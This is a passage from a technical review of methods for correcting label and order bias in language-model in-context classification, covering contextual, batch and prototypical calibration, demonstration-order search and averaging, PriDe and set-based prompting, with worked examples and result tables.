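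Wang and colleagues tested whether the method would make Qwen3-8B less sensitive to the order of the labels. Across five datasets, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and the share of answers that changed when they reversed the scale's numbering rose by 3.3 points. If reversing the numbers only shifted the offset, an accurate estimate of the offset for each version of the prompt would have made the answers agree more often. So either the dummy input gave poor estimates, or the reversal changed how the model responded to the texts.

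### Sentence pairs

The main objection is that no input is free of content, which is clearest in tasks that compare two texts. In QNLI, for example, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The usual dummy input replaces both the question and the sentence with "N/A". Zhou and colleagues argue that a model can treat the two identical strings as a match, which biases the estimate towards "entailment", the label for pairs that fit together. Subtracting that estimate then lowers the score for "entailment" on every real pair.

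The tests used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with one demonstration per label. MNLI and CB, the other two tasks in the table, are entailment tasks like RTE. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model and task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 |
| Small, MNLI | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Small, CB | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
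| Large, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| Large, MNLI | 72.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Large, CB | 92.9 | 85.7 | 92.9 |

On QNLI, the correction lowered the small model's score from good to not far above guessing. On film reviews, where each input is a single text, it raised the same model's accuracy from 93.6% to 95.5%.

The explanation is weaker than it looks from the numbers. If the model leans towards "entailment" on the dummy pair, the correction should push its answers away from "entailment", but Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected answers on QNLI as biased towards it. The match between the two strings therefore can't be the whole reason for that failure. The method also sometimes works on sentence pairs. It helped the large PaLM 2 on two of the three tasks above, and Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured a gain of 11.7 points on a similar task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama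 3.1. It is safer to conclude that a dummy pair itself pushes the model towards an answer, and that the size and direction of this push depend on the model, so nobody can know in advance whether the correction will help.

### Can a better dummy solve the problem?

The approach may do poorly on pairs because "N/A" is a bad dummy for them. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024), which calibrates with inputs chosen to have no meaning, gives a similar explanation for its own weak results on pairs, which is that its dummies were single sentences. On CB, putting random words from the task in both places turned a 16-point loss for the small PaLM 2 into a 20-point gain. On QNLI, it still left that model 16 points worse off than no correction. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random words form accidental relations with each other and with the demonstrations.

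Entailment tasks also pose a difficulty in principle, because it is hard to construct a pair of strings for which equal scores would be correct. Two unrelated strings are a valid input whose right answer is that neither follows from the other, and identical strings entail each other.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, give up the fixed dummy and use parts of the query itself. They run the model on the full pair, on the first text alone and on the second text alone, and choose the label with the largest

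P(label | both) × log[ P(label | both)² / (P(label | first) × P(label | second)) ]

The logarithm is positive when the two texts together support a label more than they do separately. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 for the full pair, 0.8 for the first text alone and 0.7 for the second alone. The score for "true" is 0.6 × ln(0.36 / 0.56) = −0.27, and the score for "false" is 0.4 × ln(0.16 / 0.06) = 0.39. The answer changes to "false" because the model gives "true" a lower probability for the pair than for either text alone.

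Li and colleagues aim to correct a model's tendency to judge a pair of texts from only one of them. On SciTail, a set of science statements, more than 90% of the wrong answers from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model matched the answer it gave when it saw only the second text. They note that a model given only half of the pair should answer "not entailment", and that Mistral often did not. This also counts against the assumption behind contextual calibration, because by their account the correct response to an incomplete pair is "not entailment" rather than an even split between the possible answers.

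They compared the methods on 13 pair tasks without demonstrations, using three small chat models. Their method improved on the uncorrected model every time and beat all the other corrections on 9 to 12 of the tasks, depending on the model. Contextual calibration was erratic. It raised Mistral's accuracy on QNLI from 74.8% to 75.8%, but on CB it cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 39.3% to 10.7%, while their method raised it to 83.9%.

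These gains aren't evidence that the content-free input works, because the new method doesn't use one. Its baseline changes with every query, so it does more than remove a fixed offset and can change how the model ranks the pairs. It also needs two extra model runs for every query, while contextual calibration needs three for the whole prompt.

The method can also make correct answers wrong. Li and colleagues report that it fixed 61% of the QNLI answers the model had originally got wrong. Their analysis takes its examples from Phi-3-mini, whose accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 78.5%. If the 61% also refers to Phi-3-mini, the method corrected about 17 answers in every 100 and turned about 11 right ones wrong.

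## Correcting from real queries and from labelled examples

A neutral dummy input is hard to find, but anyone who runs a classifier has plenty of real queries. Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses these queries to estimate the offset. It assumes that the queries favour no label on average, so if their average scores do favour one, the context must be the cause. Other methods avoid that assumption by fitting clusters to the scores or by using labelled examples, including the demonstrations already in the prompt.

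### Batch calibration

1. Run every query in the batch through the model with the same prompt, and record the log-probability of each label.
2. For each label, average its log-probability over the batch.
3. Subtract that average from the label's log-probability on every query.
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses the method in this form as a baseline, then rescales the results into probabilities, which doesn't change any answers. The correction works with unlabelled queries. It also requires no extra runs of the model, because it reuses scores that the classifier already computes.

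With two labels, the correction subtracts the average log-odds. The three invented film reviews from the first section had log-odds of 2.7, 0.3 and −1.8, including an offset of 0.7. Their average is 0.4, and subtracting it gives 2.3, −0.1 and −2.2. The middle review, "Fine, but I checked my watch twice", goes back to "Negative". The estimate of 0.4 misses the true offset by 0.3 because the three signals average −0.3 instead of zero. In general,

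corrected log-odds = signal(query) − average signal in the batch

The offset cancels, as it does with a dummy input, but any average signal in the batch becomes a new offset.

A service that answers queries as they arrive can't wait for a full batch, so Zhou and colleagues also give a running version. After n small batches, the next one updates the estimate by

new average = (n × old average + latest batch's average) / (n + 1)

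If four batches have averaged 0.8 and the fifth averages 1.3, the new estimate is 0.9. The earliest answers are based on the least data, and the same review can get a different answer depending on which queries came before it.

When some labelled examples exist, a third version multiplies the average by a strength γ before subtracting it. A γ of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and a γ of 1 is ordinary batch calibration. Zhou and colleagues tried values from −5 to 5 and kept the one that scored best on 128 labelled examples per label. With the small PaLM 2, this raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. The largest gain was 8.9 points on the entailment task CB, which is five more correct answers on 56 test items.

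The main results also come from PaLM 2, a 2023 model family, given one demonstration per label. The figures are accuracy percentages, averaged over five sets of demonstrations. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MRPC and QQP test whether a model can tell if two texts mean the same thing.

| Model and task | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
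|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| Large, all 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Small, CB | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 78.2 |
| Large, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 87.9 |
| Large, BoolQ | 90.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 64.4 | 90.1 |
| Large, MRPC | 73.2 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 70.4 |
| Large, QQP | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 79.6 |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models, and its advantage was clearest on text-pair tasks, where dummy inputs do badly. On QNLI, the large model gained 23 points, so its raw scores must already have ranked the pairs well. The same model lost about three points on each of MRPC and QQP. Without demonstrations, the small model's average rose only from 63.0% to 64.1% in a single run, and its accuracy on CB fell from 85.7% to 67.9%.

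Zhou and colleagues report strong average results from only about ten unlabelled queries. But even when half of all queries are positive, a random sample of ten will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

On the entailment task RTE, they also tried ten pairs of label words, including emoji. Correction raised accuracy for every pair, and the range across pairs went from 65.3%–81.2% to 70.0%–84.1%. Reordering four demonstrations made little difference to the corrected accuracy, so on this task order affected accuracy mostly by changing the offset.

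### When one label dominates the batch

Suppose that 90 of 100 queries are positive and 10 are negative, and that the model gets all of them right:

| Queries | Correct answer | Log-odds | After correction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Positive | +2.5 | +1.125 | Positive |
| 45 | Positive | +1.0 | −0.375 | Negative, now wrong |
| 10 | Negative | −2.0 | −3.375 | Negative |

The average log-odds are (45 × 2.5 + 45 × 1 − 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.375. Subtracting this average makes 45 right answers wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives a threshold of 1.135 instead, which flips the same 45 answers.

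The model had no offset to remove, but batch calibration treated the mix of queries as a bias in the prompt. With the same kinds of queries but equal numbers of each label, the average would be −0.125 and every answer would stay right. In this example, batch calibration starts to turn right answers wrong once more than 80% of the queries are positive. The mix of queries for a spam filter or a monitor for rare faults can easily be more lopsided than that.

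An uneven mix could also explain the losses on MRPC and QQP, though those results alone can't confirm it. Here, any γ between about −1.45 and 0.73 keeps all 100 answers right, so the version with an adjustable strength avoids the error, but it needs a labelled sample to find a γ in that range.

### Clusters instead of an average

*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) doesn't require an even mix of labels. Each query gives one score per label, so with two labels it is a point on a plane. The method assumes that queries with the same correct label form a cluster with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and it models all the points as a weighted mixture:

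P(scores) = α₁ × Gaussian₁(scores) + … + α_N × Gaussian_N(scores)

Each Gaussian has its own centre, width and tilt, and α is the share of queries in that cluster. Expectation-maximisation fits the Gaussians. It starts from a guess, estimates how likely each point is to belong to each cluster, adjusts the clusters to match, and repeats the last two steps. A further step matches clusters to labels. A new query then gets the label whose Gaussian gives its scores the highest density.

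In the example with 90 positive queries, a good fit would put the points at +1 and +2.5 in one cluster and those at −2 in the other, and every answer would be right. But a fit could also give the strongly positive reviews their own cluster and group the mildly positive ones with the negatives. There is no way to determine from unlabelled scores alone which grouping matches the labels, and different starting guesses can lead to different results.

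Having more numbers to estimate also makes the fit less stable. Two labels need 11 numbers for the centres, shapes and shares, and 14 labels need 1,679, whereas batch calibration needs only one average per label. Zhou and colleagues restarted the fitting 100 times for each task, and the results still varied widely. On BoolQ, the large PaLM 2 model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across the five sets of demonstrations.

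They found that prototypical calibration needs more than 500 unlabelled queries to stabilise, and four of their 13 tasks had fewer. Yet it did well on those four tasks, and its worst failures came on BoolQ and QNLI, which have thousands of queries. Too little data therefore can't be the main reason for those failures, which probably happened because the clusters didn't correspond to the labels.

### Using the labels of the demonstrations

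The demonstrations in a prompt come with correct answers, so they can also serve as test cases. For the test to be fair, the prompt must not contain the answer to the example being tested. Given eight demonstrations, for example, Reif and Schwartz remove one, have the model label it using the other seven, and repeat this for each of the eight.

They then average the probabilities among the positive demonstrations and among the negative ones, and use the midpoint of the two averages as the baseline, so that a common label doesn't dominate it. In the 90-to-10 example, doing the same with log-odds gives a baseline of (1.75 − 2) / 2 = −0.125, and all 100 answers stay right. The estimate comes from slightly different prompts, because removing a positive demonstration leaves a negative majority among the rest. Reif and Schwartz found that the method clearly beat contextual and domain-context calibration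 with eight or 16 demonstrations. With four, it often matched the better of the two.

Supervised calibration, the method of Gundem and colleagues, uses the same technique to fit a multiplier as well as an offset. For each label except one reference label, it learns w and b in w × m + b, the formula from the first section. Here m is the label's log-odds against the reference label. With four demonstrations, it might put two in the prompt and have the model score the other two. The prompt pair can be chosen and ordered in 12 ways, which gives up to 24 scored examples, but they involve only four distinct texts. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable.

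With so few texts, the correction can easily fit noise. One safeguard penalises corrections that give different answers for the same text under different sub-prompts. Another keeps the vector (w, b) close in direction, on average across labels, to (1, 0), the values that leave the scores unchanged.

With two labels, a positive w adds little. The corrected score is above zero whenever m is above −b / w, so the correction just moves the threshold. Only a negative w changes the choices in a way that a shift cannot. With more labels, different factors can change which label scores highest, even if all the factors are positive.

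Gundem and colleagues tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters on nine tasks. Macro-F1 was on average 11.1 points higher than with no correction and 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration, the best competing method. A restricted version with w fixed at 1 also beat the older methods, so part of the gain comes from a better estimate of the offset. Some may also come from averaging predictions over several sub-prompts, since scores rose with the number of sub-prompts.

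In their best-known result, the rise from about 25% to 44% on five-class sentiment, the learned values for "negative" against "very negative" averaged w = −0.19 and b = −1.29. With these values, the correction would choose "negative" over "very negative" only when the model's original log-odds were below −6.8. For most reviews, it would therefore choose "very negative" whichever of the two labels the model originally scored higher. This is less impressive than correctly reading a reversed signal, though averages over five runs may hide better individual fits.

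The method is also slower than the simpler corrections, which took about 10.5 seconds for 256 queries with four demonstrations. It took 23 seconds using one sub-prompt of each size and 135 seconds using six of each.

### Prompts whose demonstrations change with each query

Many systems search a database for the examples most similar to each query, so each query has its own context and its own offset. A batch average then mixes different offsets, and estimating each one separately multiplies the number of model runs. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the offset from the examples as the model processes them.

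Just before the model reaches a demonstration's label, it already assigns a probability to each possible label. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that follows:

surprise = −ln P(correct label | text, earlier demonstrations)

A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61. Tan and colleagues expected surprising labels to shift the model's later answers more. They tested this by adding single examples to a fixed prompt for four two-label tasks. Among examples with the same label, higher surprise was associated with a larger shift towards that label. They also found a general shift away from the most recent label, which is the opposite of recency bias and consistent with the swings that Guo and Yuan found.

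The correction turns each demonstration into one number per label. If the correct label is "Positive" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the numbers are −ln 0.2 = +1.61 for "Positive" and ln 0.8 = −0.22 for "Negative". A small recurrent network takes these numbers in order and outputs an adjustment for each label. The method adds this adjustment to the label's log-probability on the query. The network learns from labelled queries, while the language model stays unchanged.

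Tan and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on eight tasks, with three retrieved demonstrations per query. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | No correction | Batch, one average for all | Batch, separate for each query | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 74.1 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.0 |

Even a single average helped, so part of the offset must stay the same when the demonstrations change. Half of the larger model's gain from surprise calibration came from MNLI, where accuracy rose by 14 points.

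An ablation casts doubt on how much the size of the surprise matters. Tan and colleagues replaced every number with +1 or −1, so the network received only the sequence of demonstration labels. On MNLI, the smaller model's accuracy was 66.8% without correction, 76.3% with the original numbers and 77.0% with only the labels. On QNLI, the figures were 72.7%, 78.2% and 77.3%. Most of the gain on these tasks therefore came from learning how sequences of labels bias the model. On film reviews, however, accuracy with only the labels was slightly lower than without correction.

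### Instruction training and light fine-tuning

A developer can also change the model instead of its scores. Reif and Schwartz compared both approaches on ten models from 2023, half of them trained to follow instructions, using the 279 tasks described earlier. Instruction training made accuracy more even across labels, but a lot of bias remained. With at most two demonstrations, instruction-trained Llama-2 models still scored 0.6 or more on the measure of uneven accuracy, where 0 means equal accuracy on every label. Llama-2's instruction training also included some of the test tasks, which may have made the bias look smaller than it would be on new tasks.

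Instruction-trained models often did worse on a second measure, which is how far a model's average label probabilities are from an even split when each correct label is given equal weight. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a model gives "Positive" 95% on every positive review and 35% on every negative one. Its average is 65%, 15 points from an even split, but all its answers are right. A model that gives "Positive" 55% on every review is only five points from an even split, yet it never answers "Negative". A higher score on the second measure therefore suggests that the model may get close cases wrong, but doesn't prove that it gives more wrong answers.

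Contextual calibration worsened label bias in the instruction-trained models, and domain-context calibration mostly failed to help them when prompts had eight or more demonstrations. This is possibly because instruction training uses carefully written inputs, so strings such as "N/A" or jumbled words are unlike anything these models learned to answer.

Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained a separate set for each prompt on 16 labelled examples, making five passes over them. Performance improved in every setting, by far more than with either dummy-input method, and accuracy became more even across labels. But the average probabilities moved further from an even split. With eight or 16 demonstrations, the leave-one-out correction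 performed nearly as well as fine-tuning and did better on both bias measures, with much less computation.

Training can change both the offset and how well the model tells the labels apart, so it may help where a shift can't. But it needs access to the weights and, in this form, must be repeated whenever the prompt changes.

### Forty-five collapsed prompts

In October 2026, Guo and Yuan compared the corrections on their 45 collapsed combinations of model and label words. They counted a combination as rebalanced if each label made up more than 20% of the answers after correction. Contextual calibration rebalanced only 16 combinations, and pointwise mutual information scoring only four. Domain-context calibration also rebalanced 16, 15 of them the same ones as contextual calibration. Among 41 healthy combinations, contextual calibration disrupted two and pointwise mutual information scoring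 disrupted five.

Batch calibration rebalanced all 45 combinations, but subtracting the average always puts scores on both sides of zero, and even random numbers would then split about evenly. The queries also contained equal numbers of both labels, which is the best case for the method. Accuracy recovered in 36 combinations and reached at least 89% in 25 of those.

Guo and Yuan conclude that the corrected scores in the other nine held no information about the query. This is consistent with the results for eight of them, where no threshold they tried worked. In the ninth, Llama-3 with "ancient" and "modern", contextual calibration succeeded where batch calibration failed, so a different threshold could still help, although the outputs for this pair varied between versions of the experiment. A negative scaling factor wouldn't help the other eight either, since answers that are right half the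 time are still right half the time when reversed. Different label words may still work, as "strong" and "weak" did for the film reviews.

The pattern held in two follow-up experiments. With three new pairs of label words, batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions and restored accuracy in 207 (69%). With four labels, it rebalanced 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration rebalanced only 49. Guo and Yuan regard batch calibration as a way to locate the bias rather than a fix for systems in use, because it needs a batch of test queries. The running version partly addresses that objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of an uneven mix.

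### System logs

*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, September 2026) reports much worse results on a practical task. Qwen2.5-14B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small judged whether five lines from a computer system's log showed a fault. Half of the cases showed a fault. The study tested each model on four collections of logs with three kinds of prompt, making 24 configurations. The table shows how many were lopsided, meaning that the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases.

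| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Batch calibration's 12 failures are surprising, since subtracting an average normally splits the scores more evenly. Very skewed scores could cause them. If 90 cases have log-odds of +6 and ten have −4, the average is 5, and the 90 are still positive after subtracting it. An average from a poorly matched batch could also cause the failures, and the counts aren't enough to tell which happened. They also don't include accuracy, so it's unclear whether the corrections made the answers better or worse.

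Retrieved examples worked better than either correction. They came from the same collection of logs and were labelled with the right answers, so they could help the model tell faults from normal activity as well as shift its offset. In a separate evaluation based on the models' written answers, retrieval raised F1, a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, from 0.51–0.73 without examples to 0.88–0.94 on two of the collections. Patel and colleagues excluded the case being classified from the search but not its near-duplicates, which may have inflated the gain.

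### When label probabilities are missing

All the score corrections above need the probability of every label, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Counting the model's answers on a test set with a known mix of labels can still reveal a strong bias toward one label, but the counts don't show which answers were close calls and should change.

Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the bias of closed models by sampling answers at a high temperature, and warn that this may be less precise. Sampling divides the log-odds by the temperature, so a higher temperature makes the less likely label appear more often. If the log-odds are 6 at a temperature of 1, that label appears about once in 400 samples. At a temperature of 2, the log-odds fall to 3 and it appears about once in 21. A hundred samples would then include about five instances of it, and doubling the log-odds estimated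 from those samples gives the original log-odds with a standard error of about 0.9. This works for one-token labels if the service doesn't cut off unlikely tokens. It also requires many samples for every query, because the correction needs the query's own score as well as the offset.

Open-ended answers are even harder to calibrate. Dhar and colleagues point out that scoring every possible output would take a great deal of computation, and that free text often has no clear standard of correctness to calibrate against. Guo and Yuan applied the contextual correction while diffusion models were generating their answers. They tested 96 conditions, not all of which had collapsed. The correction cleanly repaired only four and overcorrected some that had not collapsed. In one of the overcorrected conditions, the share of "safe" answers fell from 60% to 23%.

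Reasoning before the answer creates another difficulty, even when the service does return probabilities. The probability of a label is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(label | query) = sum over reasoning texts r of P(r | query) × P(label | query, r)

A single run produces only one reasoning text r. If that text ends with "so the review is negative", the log-odds at the final word might be −12, and subtracting an offset of 0.7 would not change the answer. Any bias from the demonstrations has already affected the reasoning. Running the model many times and counting its final answers would estimate the whole sum, but this requires generating many full answers per query.

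The remaining option is to change the prompt by using different label words, retrieved examples or a different balance of demonstrations. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) offers some support for using the balance to offset an existing bias. It studied language models that grade other models' answers and already tend to be lenient. Demonstrations skewed towards acceptance greatly increased acceptances, while an equal skew towards rejection left the verdicts in line with human consensus. This would happen if the two biases add, since a push towards rejection would cancel part of the leniency. But iLLaDA, which favoured "safe" without demonstrations, answered "unsafe" to everything after a balanced set, so any such correction needs testing on labelled examples before use.

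## Searching over orders and averaging them

Some orders of the same demonstrations work much better than others. A prompt writer can search for a good order, or run several orders and combine their answers. Both require extra runs of the model. A third approach changes how the model processes the prompt so that the order of the demonstrations can't affect the answer.

### Searching without labelled data

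If the only labelled examples are the four demonstrations in the prompt, there is nothing left to test an order on. Lu and colleagues got around this by using GPT-2 and GPT-3 to generate the test inputs:

1. Arrange the four demonstrations in all 24 orders.
2. Run the model on each order without a query and let it continue the text. After a series of labelled reviews, the continuation is usually another labelled review.
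3. Discard the generated labels, which may be wrong, and pool the texts.
4. Classify every pooled text under each of the 24 orders.
5. Score each order by how evenly its answers are spread over the labels, and keep the top four.

The score is the entropy of the answers,

entropy = −Σ p(label) × ln p(label)

where p(label) is the share of texts that received that label. An order that labels 90% of the texts positive scores 0.33, and one that labels 55% positive scores 0.69, which is almost the maximum for two labels. A second version of the score averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions, so it penalises orders that make the model very confident about every text.

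Choosing orders by the first score raised accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over 11 tasks, and choosing them by the second raised it by 9.6%. On film reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 averaged 66.8% accuracy over all orders, 81.8% over the four selected orders, and 86.1% over the actual best four. The largest GPT-3 did well with almost any order and did not improve.

An even spread of answers suggests a small offset, so the search favours orders that bias the model least. But, as with batch calibration, evenly spread answers can still be wrong. On the entailment tasks RTE and CB, GPT-2's accuracy stayed close to chance whichever orders the search selected.

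The search also assumes that the labels are equally common. *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* (Xu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption when the true shares are known. If 90% of reviews are positive, its method ranks orders higher when the model's average probability of "Positive" is closer to 90%. Choosing orders using only an empty query gave an average accuracy of 71.2% over 13 tasks. Using unlabelled texts and assuming an even mix gave 73.1%, and replacing that assumption with the known shares gave 74.0%. Knowing the shares adds little, partly because some of the tasks have balanced labels.

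### Searching with labelled data

Li and colleagues, who found that order matters almost as much as the choice of examples, also searched for good orders using labelled data. They drew 128 random orders, measured the accuracy of each on 1,000 labelled examples, and tested the most accurate one on 500 others. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order picked using the test answers. Tasks with free-form answers needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. Using about 250 labelled examples to choose the order worked nearly as well as using 1,000.

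An average order already reaches about 90% of the best accuracy, which makes the 98% figure less impressive. Across 12 small models and three of the classification tasks, mean accuracy was 54.2% for an average order, 58.8% for the selected order and 59.8% for the best one. Much of the improvement came from a few large gains. With the selected order, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.6% to 63.7% on the encyclopedia topics in DBPedia, while a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters lost about one point on the same task.

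Testing 32 orders on 250 examples takes 8,000 runs. Keeping a single order and fitting an offset correction on the same examples takes 250. Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether the search is worth the extra runs.

The best order of examples for one set of mathematics problems did not help on another. Averaged over nine models, accuracy on the competition problems in MATH was 18.8% with the best order found for MATH, 14.8% with an average order and 14.5% with the order that had worked best on GSM8K. On GSM8K, accuracy was 40.0% with both the best order for MATH and an average order.

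This is a weak test of whether good orders carry over from one prompt to another, because the shuffles started from alphabetically sorted lists. The third problem in one prompt had nothing in common with the third in the other, so there was little reason to expect the same shuffle to suit both. A principle such as "put easy problems first" might still carry over.

### Averaging over orders

Averaging avoids having to decide which order is best. Suppose a model compares two answers, X and Y. It prefers the content of X by 0.3 in log-odds, and it gives whichever answer comes first a bonus of 0.9. The log-odds in favour of X are

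X first: 0.3 + 0.9 = +1.2
Y first: 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6
Mean: (1.2 − 0.6) / 2 = +0.3

The model chooses X in one order and Y in the other, but the mean recovers the preference for X. Averaging the probabilities of X, 77% and 35%, gives 56%, which also selects X. Counting each order as one vote gives a tie, so if a system returns only its answers, breaking the tie would take more orders or repeated samples.

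The bonus cancels completely only if it is the same for both answers. If X gains 0.9 from coming first but Y gains only 0.5, the mean is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The mean still doesn't depend on which answer the user listed first, but part of the bias remains.

Averaging over the order of demonstrations leaves even more of the bias. If one order has an offset of 1.1 towards "Positive" and another has an offset of 0.3, the average is still 0.7. Averaging shrinks only the part of the bias that varies with order. A preference for the word "Positive", or the effect of a positive majority among the demonstrations, is present in every order and has to be corrected separately.

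Using every order soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows. Rotations require far fewer orders. They are produced by repeatedly moving the first item to the end, as in ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that across the full set every item appears once in every position.

| Items | Runs for all orders | Runs for rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 8 |
| 20 | about 2.4 quintillion | 20 |

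Rotations keep most neighbours together. B directly follows A in three of the four orders above, so any effect of that pairing remains after averaging. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B to choose from lists of options, then measured how much the order still mattered. Shuffling the options changed about 7% of answers from a single run. When they averaged over rotations, it changed 3.0% of Qwen's answers and 2.3% of Gemma's.

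Averaging the log-odds over a few random orders is another option that takes little compute. The typical effect of order on the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so four orders halve it and 16 reduce it to a quarter.

### PriDe and multiple-choice questions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic to measure a position preference instead of cancelling it. They first showed how strong the preference could be on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to option A, but 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 scored highest with the answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%).

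Option A is both the first in the list and the one with the letter A. To separate the effects of position and letter, Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied between letters. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters and 1.0 when they removed them. The bias in that model therefore came mostly from the letters, although other models showed a less regular pattern.

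In some newer models, an option's position seems to matter more than its letter. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B changed 14.0% of its answers when Teng and colleagues reassigned only the letters, and 22.7% when they moved the options along with their letters.

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, tracks the slot instead of the answer. In the earlier example, the first slot leads the second by 1.2 when it contains X. When it contains Y, it leads by −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6. The mean is 0.9, which is exactly the bonus for coming first, because the content of the answers has cancelled out. With more options, the method averages the log-probability of each slot over all rotations and turns the averages back into probabilities, called the prior. For a new question it then uses

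corrected P(answer) ∝ P(slot containing the answer) / prior(slot)

If the first slot leads by 0.5 on a new question, subtracting 0.9 gives −0.4, and the second answer wins. This is the same division as in contextual calibration, but the reference point comes from real questions instead of "N/A". This method also avoids the main weakness of batch calibration, because rotation puts the right answer in every slot equally often, however the right answers were originally distributed.

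PriDe runs every rotation for only a small share of the questions. Using 5% of 1,000 four-option questions to estimate the prior takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 runs, compared with 4,000 for rotating all of them. Averaged over 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than full averaging did when both were limited to a small number of extra runs. The estimated prior was similar whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions. It also transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

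PriDe assumes that the preference is the same for every question, so it removes only a fixed offset. The preference can also change with the demonstrations. The 30-billion-parameter Llama was biased against option C with no demonstrations but towards it with five, so a new set of demonstrations requires a new estimate. PriDe is also limited to correcting the probability of the first token, the option letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models write out in full, and argues that these models are more robust than first-token tests suggest.

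### Designs in which order can't matter

Sorting the options alphabetically guarantees the same answer for every initial order, without extra model calls. But it does not remove the bias, because the answers still depend on the arbitrary choice of sorting direction. When Teng and colleagues sorted from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of the trained Gemma's answers and 8.5% of the trained Qwen's changed, with no difference in accuracy.

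McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, removed the order from the model's input altogether. Their method, set-based prompting, applies to a chosen group of texts, such as answer options or demonstrations. It makes two changes:

- Every text in the group starts at the same position number, as if each came first.
- No text in the group can attend to another, though everything after the group can attend to all of them.

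Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So if the position numbers and the pattern of attention are the same for every order of the examples, the output must be the same. The proof applies to any transformer, and the method requires no training.

The guarantee can reduce accuracy, because models were not trained on such input. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the options on MMLU. With set-based prompting, Llama 2 models did at least as well as under a typical order, but Llama 3 did as badly as under its worst order. The loss was larger in Teng and colleagues' tests, where the method scored 50.9% with Qwen3-8B and 48.1% with Gemma 4 12B without training. Ordinary letter prompts scored 77.9% and 80.4%, but the models given those prompts had been trained on similar questions, which exaggerates the gap.

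McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested set-based prompting on demonstrations in one small experiment. They used four labelled statements about finance, three with one label and one with the other, and put the odd one first or last. Set-based prompting often did better than a baseline that counted an answer as correct if the model got it right in either order. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the method works with dozens of demonstrations or on current models.

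Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained a model on prompts in the set format and report significantly better accuracy on multiple-choice questions, including two tests not used in training. Teng and colleagues' version of Set-LLM, a related design that also requires training, reached 72.1% with Qwen and 75.5% with Gemma, still about five points below the ordinary prompt.

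*RoToR* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model can't combine or compare texts that can't attend to each other. An earlier method, PINE, deals with this by treating each text in turn as if it were last in the list, so it can attend to all the others. RoToR builds on the same idea.

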